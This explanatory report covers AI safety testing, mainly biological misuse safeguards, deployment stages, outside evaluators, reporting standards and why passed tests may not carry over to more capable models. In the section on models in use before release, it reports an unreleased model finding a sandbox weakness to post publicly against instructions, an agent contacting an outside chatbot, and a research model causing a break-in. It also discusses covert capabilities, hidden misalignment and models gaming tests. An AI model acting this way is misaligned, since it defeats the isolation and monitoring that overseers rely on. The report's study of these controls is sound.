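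Once a developer learns of the failures on an unseen test and trains against them, the test is no longer unseen, and testers need another. Good new tests take time to write. BioTIER needed 15 specialists and three rounds of expert review. But SecureBio had only a week between receiving the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and about a week, from April 2 to April 9, for its whole assessment of GPT-5.5. With deadlines like these, testers will rely mostly on tests they already have.

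A fix can also make a model refuse harmless requests. For example, people who improve DNA screening have to study how orders might get past it, and a model that refuses to discuss the subject can't help them. Only a test with harmless requests on related subjects would reveal this problem.

### The case for releasing and correcting

Developers don't expect to find every problem before launch, so they use an approach called iterative deployment. They release a model to a limited group or behind strict safeguards, learn from how people use it, and then correct mistakes or widen access. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* summarizes the idea: "We use real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful." OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessments to continue after deployment and to draw on post-release monitoring, investigations of serious incidents, and experience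 with other models already in use.

The main argument for iterative deployment is that testers can't think of everything that millions of people will try. CSIS applies this argument to dangerous-capability tests and concludes that government agencies buying frontier models should require recurring tests, incident reports and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

Another argument against waiting for better safeguards is that it delays access for every user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked because it wanted the model to reach "as many of our users as possible, as quickly as possible". The broad filter let people in other fields use the model while engineers worked on a narrower one. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

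A developer that starts with strict safeguards and loosens them will mostly frustrate people with harmless questions through its early mistakes, whereas one that waits for something to go wrong before tightening loose safeguards may make dangerous mistakes first. Anthropic took the first approach with Fable 5, and accepted many false alarms because misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

### Loosening Fable 5's biology filters

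Anthropic changed the filters on August 7, about two months after launch, though the US export order had kept the model offline for more than two weeks of that time. In Anthropic's tests, the updated system passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model.

Fable 5 can now help people understand symptoms, read laboratory results and study biology, and it can give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic therefore says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and wants to serve people who do that work through trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to some Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

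This is a fair example of correction after release. Anthropic launched with a filter it knew was too broad and removed many needless blocks within weeks. But it may not have needed to release the model to learn how. Anthropic credits the improvement to rewritten rules, expert advice and new training data, and with more time it could presumably have produced all three before launch.

Release made the over-blocking harder to ignore. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that it became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

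User complaints are mostly about filters that block too much. A nurse whose question gets blocked may well complain, while someone who gets hazardous help past the filter has good reason to keep quiet. A developer who relies on user feedback will therefore hear many reasons to loosen a filter and hardly any to tighten it. Anthropic did check whether its new classifier would miss harmful requests, and says that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That wording allows for some misses, and nobody outside the company can tell from it how many there are.

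### Misuse that came to light after release

Developers have to look for misuse themselves, since the people misusing a model won't report it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

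| What the scientist was working on | What the biological classifier did | What help Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked all the related requests | None at first, then editing once the operator had regained access |
| Plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
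| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let the work through | A complete draft from Opus 5 in about an hour |
| Software for designing molecules based on venoms | Let most of the work through | Help building a collection of toxins and the design software |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Let most of the work through | Research help and quarterly progress reports |

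A capability test couldn't have revealed most of this, because it can show that a model is able to help with a task, but not who will ask for help or how they will get access. The first case began with one blocked request in May 2026. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Some requests that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead.

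Detecting the misuse gave Anthropic useful information, which it shared with governments and the other AI companies affected. Anthropic also banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. By then the virus research had moved beyond a funding proposal, and Claude was helping to edit its results.

The bird-flu case is more encouraging because classifiers reduced the possible harm before anyone at Anthropic knew about the researcher. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models forced the researcher to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited help, much less than a more capable model would have given.

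The poxvirus application and the two toxin projects got through because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were experts doing research that might lead to medicines. The toxin researcher did ask Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports, a warning sign that is much easier to recognise from a long history of use than from a single question. The poxvirus draft took only an hour, so a review the next day could have led to a ban but couldn't have undone the help.

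Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that the safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This conclusion corrects the design of the safeguards, and evidence from real use supports it better than another refusal test would.

The five cases are weak evidence of how common such work is, because Anthropic picked them from those it had detected. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The company doesn't take any of this as evidence that an attack using Claude is imminent.

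### Harms that are rare, late or impossible to undo

Monitoring can find suspicious use, but a developer can't wait for an attack to learn whether its safeguards are good enough. It wouldn't learn much from the absence of attacks either. Suppose that releasing a model would lead to one additional biological attack every ten years on average. The chance of seeing no such attack in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be

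e^(−2/120) ≈ 0.98,

or 98%. If the model added no risk at all, the chance would be 100%. Two quiet months would therefore tell the developer almost nothing about which of these was true, although one extra attack per decade would be a terrible result. Over-blocking is much easier to measure. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless question in 20, a sample of 1,000 such questions should contain about 50 mistakes.

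The effects may also arrive late. Someone who gets useful advice from a model might need months or years to act on it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Even after an attack, investigators might struggle to tell whether a model had helped. Iterative deployment is therefore a poor way to find out how often a model contributes to a catastrophe, although it works well for improving a filter that annoys thousands of people a day.

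Developers also need control of a model to correct it after release, and they give up that control when they release its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a Tsinghua University capstone project (Zhang, 2026), argues that this loss of control makes every test before an open-weight release more important. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and people can privately train a copy to stop refusing requests.

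If OpenAI had published the weights of the early GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone who preferred that version could have kept it even after OpenAI published a corrected one a week later. Without the filters, that copy would have refused SecureBio's requests only 2.1% of the time. OpenAI does release some open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Zhang relays OpenAI's finding from August 2025 that this model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how.

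An open-weight developer would therefore want proof before release that a model is safe, but testing can't provide it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Developers of closed models can't get this proof either, but they can limit the damage if a model they thought was safe turns out not to be.

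### Models in use before release

A model can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". OpenAI had said in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. It had just paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its isolated environments and extend its monitoring.

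The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal cybersecurity test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. A safety check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and might never have taken place.

OpenAI describes a less harmful case from another internal evaluation. An unreleased model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest rules asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

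OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The document sets out three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account, summarises the stages. "Alignment" in the table means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

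| Stage | How people use the model | Safeguards OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

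OpenAI relies on isolation during research because a model may not have finished its safety training, and because researchers may run it at a scale that no ordinary customer would. In one case, they set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the isolation first.

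On September 20, an agent in training used a configuration mistake to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would not shorten the time people need to understand an alert and decide what to do, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September.

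When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model gets access to the internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and parts of the company's internal systems. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. In some of these tests, OpenAI replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI uses the same settings internally as it does for the public on its classifiers against biological and cyber misuse, and it continues to monitor everything its frontier models produce.

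Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for dangerous patterns across several accounts. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI also limits attackers' opportunities by offering some of its strongest abilities only to vetted users, through Rosalind for the life sciences and Daybreak for cyber defence.

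These stages apply more widely than the older rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But they still place outside testing before public release rather than before internal use, so employees could be working with a model whose biological abilities no outside expert has measured. A company's staff are fewer and easier to identify than its customers, but internal access isn't always limited to a small group. Anthropic discovered that about 50,000 contractors had been using its models without the biological filters.

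OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexities that are hard to predict.

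## Outside evaluators, governments and published reports

Most of the evidence behind a release decision comes from the company that wants to release the model. Outside evaluators can check this evidence, but the developer usually decides which version they test, how long they have and what they can publish. Governments have their own testing institutes, and some laws now require developers to disclose part of their safety work.

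### What an outside evaluator needs

Outside evaluators need a version of the model close to the one the public will get. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but later training can change the model, so evaluators need the launch candidate to confirm their results. They also need the model both with and without its safeguards.

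Some claims can't be checked just by testing the model. Anthropic based its judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 largely on experts' opinions of the model's work in long exercises. An outsider with access only to the model would have to repeat those exercises. Given the transcripts, the graders' notes and the individual ratings, the outsider could check within days whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from them.

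Evaluators' right to publish affects how much readers can learn from published reports. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three. If the developers block those three reports, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. Each of the seven may be accurate, but readers can't tell whether a model without a report was never tested or was found to have a problem.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, also calls for expertise and independence. Evaluators must understand how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

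### Four evaluators compared

SecureBio specialises in biology, while METR mostly studies whether AI systems could escape human control or speed up AI research. The other two evaluators in the table are government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

| Evaluator | Versions and information | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, at OpenAI | Several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards | 18 days to its final report | Published its own findings 15 days after release |
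| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Continuing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| AISI | Pre-release models, some with safeguards off | Varies, and its first round on Fable 5 was brief | Publishes its own reports |
| CAISI | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Little public detail | Anthropic announced CAISI's conclusion |

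METR has the most generous terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news account, reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

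Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence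 it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but they know this. They also have some evidence that METR doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's view. METR read a private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. None of this work concerned weapons. A biological assessment on the same terms would have more redactions, because some of the evidence could help an attacker as well as a competitor.

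OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, these included an assessment of whether the model could plan laboratory work. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delays matter because a warning that arrives after the launch can't affect the decision to launch.

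None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors specialises in biology or chemistry. SecureBio still tests OpenAI's models, but as an outside evaluator that works from what OpenAI sends it. At both companies, the embedded assessors mostly study whether models behave as intended, and the people who know most about pathogens have less access.

The independence of outside evaluators is also unsettled. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in models reaching the market. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see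 or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### The missing check on Mythos 5.1

The critics who questioned the computing budget in Anthropic's RNA test had a more serious complaint about the same system card. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, and the critics saw no sign that it was working towards one for its system cards. It had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as what the model might do when acting by itself.

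They accepted Anthropic's finding on CB-2, but objected that it depended on the subjective judgements of a few experts and that Anthropic had become less confident in it. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow.

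This request seems reasonable. It wouldn't require a new trial, and the assessor could keep hazardous details private. It would also bring in a second group of experts, which matters because Anthropic's own panels are so small.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the complaint directly. Its October announcement names SecureBio as one of its evaluators, which may lead to the kind of check the critics wanted, but the announcement came after the release of Mythos 5.1. AISI could have provided such a check earlier if Anthropic had given it the model.

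### Who gets to test first

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at a time when the US government wanted to see new models before Britain did. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

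The public evidence for the request is therefore officials' statements to reporters, but the limited release of Mythos 5.1 is consistent with those statements. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model.

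The US government soon reversed its position. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which suggests that the access resumed.

There is a case for letting a country secure its own systems before a model with strong hacking ability goes abroad. The case is weaker for biology, because a second team with different experts might catch something the first missed, and a disease could spread across borders. Testing in sequence also leaves the second government less time. If a developer plans to launch in four weeks and the first government takes three, the second has one week.

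AISI's access to models is also fragile because developers grant it voluntarily. In this episode, a request from another government was apparently enough to interrupt its access to one of the year's most capable models.

### When the right answer is secret

Governments are hard to replace as evaluators when the knowledge needed to judge a model's answer is classified. A biologist can usually compare a model's advice with published research and laboratory experience, but in the United States much of the information about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law, even if someone outside the government works it out independently. A private evaluator without clearance can't check a model's answers against that information and might not recognise a dangerous answer.

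In 2025, Anthropic left nuclear testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic didn't publish the results. The agency had given it only high-level results and guidance, so even Anthropic couldn't see exactly which answers had worried the testers.

Some chemical questions raise the same difficulty. Much of chemistry is public, but governments also hold unpublished records from old weapons programmes and defensive research. Their experts can tell whether a model has reproduced unpublished information that an outside chemist might mistake for a guess.

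Secrecy lets these assessments draw on more information but makes them harder for anyone else to check. If an agency announces that a model passed, readers can't see example questions or scores, or find out how hard the testers tried. The agency could still publish some harmless details, such as which version it tested, whether the safeguards were off, how many days the testing took and whether its experts disagreed.

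### Laws and voluntary frameworks

None of the main rules now in force requires a model to pass a government test for biological or chemical danger before its public release.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, normally with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |
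| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Tests of hacking ability | The US government |

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. One way to show compliance is to sign the voluntary EU code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

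Signatories to the code agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant. The exceptions give developers some discretion, particularly the one for similar models, because the developer has to judge the similarity before an outsider tests the model.

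California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that none took part. Readers would then at least know whether outsiders were involved, which critics of Mythos 5.1 had to ask.

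The US framework is narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, traces it to an executive order signed on June 2. Participation is voluntary, and the tests cover only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model could complete them without being asked about biology. Companies have separately signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, the president's AI task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a stricter position than the administration had taken before.

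### What published reports leave out

Most people will never see a model's raw test results, so they depend on the developer's report or on an evaluator's opinion of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries about relying on opinion to judge the risk of losing control of AI. Developers don't make standardised claims about that risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. She thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, and that researchers can't develop good standards unless they can see the evidence.

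Chemical and biological testing is more advanced, because developers agree more about which abilities would be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a reporting standard for it, a checklist covering question sets and other automated tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Similar checklists were introduced in medicine for reporting clinical trials.

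STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how testers tried to get the model to perform at its best, the model's results, how those results compare with human or other baselines, and how the developer reached its conclusion. For example, a report should name the exact version tested, state which safeguards were on, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. It should also disclose how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement about what they meant.

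Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as AISI, and publishing a statement from that body. The same arrangement could work for classified tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025, choosing companies that already disclosed a lot. Because some criteria are alternatives, they counted 23 in all. Together, the reports fully met eight of these, partly met another eight and did not meet the remaining seven. Individual tests met a much smaller share. The best-documented test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met only five of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial credit.

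| Report | What was missing | How it affects the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scores from human experts | The model beat older Gemini models, but readers couldn't tell that it also beat experts on three of six tests |
| OpenAI's o3 | The effect of using an easier form of the VCT | o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, although o3 was better |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | An example from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons | Readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts |

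The o3 case is the clearest. OpenAI had asked o1 and o3 to pick one correct answer, whereas SecureBio's recommended method requires models to pick every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI couldn't have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which came out later, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide an improvement.

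The comparison between Gemini and experts on the virology test also needs some caution, because it favors the model. The experts answered a harder format of the test than the model did.

Uncertainty also matters for the private Anthropic test, which has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points. If a model got 70% on a test of that size, the 95% interval would run from roughly 54% to 86%, treating the questions as a random sample of a larger set. A ten-point difference between two models might not be enough to show that one was better.

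No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission is probably the most important for a release decision. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. This would not be a rigid pass mark, and developers could revise it later if they explained why.

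These reports are more than a year old and came out before STREAM, so they are weak evidence about current practice. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is fairly detailed about its question sets and how it counted refusals. But Anthropic still hasn't stated what result in its expert exercises would put a model over CB-2.

Comparing companies also remains difficult. Reed and colleagues, two of whom work at GovAI, recommend that developers use STREAM as a shared checklist, copy each other's best reporting and explain any departure from a test's usual method. If a company considers some elicitation details too sensitive to publish, they suggest that an independent party check them and publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice. On the VCT, a developer could start by reporting the score under SecureBio's standard method alongside the score from any variant of its own,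 with the number of refusals and the expert score for the same format.

A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers how a test is reported, not how good it is. Perfect documentation would not have made Anthropic's old DNA-screening test any better at predicting what works in a laboratory, but it would have let an outside biologist find the fault without an invitation from the company.

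## Why a passed test may not hold for a more capable successor

Developers usually rely partly on a predecessor's test results when they judge a new model. They naturally infer that safeguards that held on the old model will hold on the new one, but this inference works only if the safeguards fail about as often as before and a failure can do about as much harm. Either can change when a model becomes more capable.

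Developers sometimes openly extend one model's risk assessment to later models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. Anthropic wrote the assessment to also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks, and listed the conditions they would have to meet. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats this extension to later models as one of Anthropic's main claims. Written conditions are useful because they let outsiders see when the assessment no longer applies.

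In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again used experience with earlier models, this time as evidence that its current ones were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (aims that their developers didn't intend). One limitation it listed for this argument was that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Evidence that a model is dangerous carries over to a new model more reliably than evidence that it is safe. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it was generally more capable than models already in that category. This reasoning is sound because a more capable model can usually do what its predecessor could, though it won't necessarily refuse the same requests.

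### Refusals can get worse

Developers train each new model to refuse harmful requests, so testers can't assume that it will refuse the same requests as its predecessor. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic sent several models single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers and other outer protections. It tested the models both over the direct connection that business customers use and with the safety instructions that the models receive on claude.ai.

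| Model | Harmful answers, direct connection | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, direct connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.9% | Not available there | 0.03% |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Over the direct connection, the newest model gave harmful answers about 1.8 times as often as Mythos 5, a difference larger than the margins of error. Developers sometimes accept more harmful answers in order to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but Mythos 5 hardly ever refused harmless requests on this test, so there were almost no such refusals to reduce.

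These figures are weak evidence about weapons. Most of the gap between the newest model and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic also graded strictly, so an answer that discouraged drug use could still count as harmful if it included practical details.

The results were more concerning in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or gave in on requests it had already declined. The overall result alone would not have shown the decline on biological weapons.

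The main reply to this worry is that developers can retest each new model, which is how Anthropic found these regressions. On claude.ai, the safety instructions brought the rate of harmful answers to single requests back to Fable 5's level. They also improved the longer conversations about biology, but business customers might not use these instructions.

New models don't always regress, either. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests about as well as Opus 4.8. But a developer can't know whether a new model has regressed without testing it, and a test catches only regressions on the subjects it covers. SecureBio noticed the missing refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra because it had a test for that kind of request.

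### The same failure rate can do more harm

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to get hazardous help from a model. Its safeguards let 1% of the attempts through, and each of those has a 0.1% chance of enabling a serious attack. The expected number of attacks is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01.

Now suppose that a more capable model replaces it, with safeguards that fail exactly as often. The new model gives better help, so each attempt that gets through has a 5% chance of enabling an attack. The expected number becomes

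1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attack rises from about 1% to about 39%, yet both models would get the same score on a refusal test.

To bring the expected number back to 0.01, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.02%, and showing this would take 50 times as much testing. By the rule of three, 300 independent requests without a failure support a claim of 1%, but a claim of 0.02% needs 15,000 without a failure. BioTIER has 398 hazardous requests, so testers would need a set almost 38 times as large.

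Developers can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by checking who users are and closing accounts after the first suspicious requests.

| What the developer does about the more capable model | Attempts | Failure rate | Expected attacks | Clean trials needed to support the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 300 |
| Makes failures 10 times rarer | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 3,000 |
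| Makes failures 50 times rarer | 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 15,000 |
| Makes failures 5 times rarer and prevents 90% of attempts | 100 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1,500 |

The last option requires far less refusal testing, but the developer then needs evidence that its account checks prevent 90% of attempts, which a refusal test can't provide. A more capable model might also attract more people who want to misuse it, which would cancel some of the benefit.

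These numbers are invented, and a fiftyfold rise between one model and the next would be extreme, but the relationship holds for smaller changes too. If a model's help becomes twice as likely to enable an attack, the developer has to halve either the failure rate or the number of attempts to keep the risk the same.

### When a model is safe because it can't do much harm

A model may pass a safety assessment because its safeguards work, or because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. Good safeguards might carry over to the next model, but inability probably won't, since developers are trying to make each model more capable.

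A clear example concerns misalignment rather than weapons. In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

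Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They describe their review as fairly lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's argument in its August report also begins with a claim of inability, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means skill at acting against their developers' wishes without anyone noticing. In September, Anthropic found these capabilities somewhat stronger in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models. It didn't think this raised the level of risk, but the August claim will become harder to defend if the trend continues.

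The CB-2 assessments also depend on the models' inability, because Anthropic's main evidence is that they have weak ideas and poor judgement. Some of those weaknesses may protect against misuse. Red-teamers of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, and those who didn't tended to carry the errors into their plans. A successor that made fewer errors would be more useful to an honest biologist, but also to a novice who couldn't have spotted them.

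It is unclear how much of this protection is left. In one exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the company that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still noticed technical details that it missed.

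Five teams are too few to support a general conclusion, and later results were less impressive. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that no report from its exercises up to Mythos 5.2 had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants still said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model. The model seems to help a great deal with research and analysis but leave a large practical gap, and nobody knows how many more releases it will take to close it.

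A developer can reasonably rely on a model's inability to do something dangerous, as long as the developer says so and measures the ability again in each new model. It is a mistake to credit the safeguards for harm that the model was too weak to cause. If a jailbreak of a weak model produced only useless advice, the absence of harm shows little about what would happen if someone jailbroke a stronger one.

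### Behaviour that testers didn't foresee

A more capable model may also behave in ways its predecessor's tests didn't cover. As models have become better at recognising tests, good results have become weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use. Cotra points out that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on the benchmarks.

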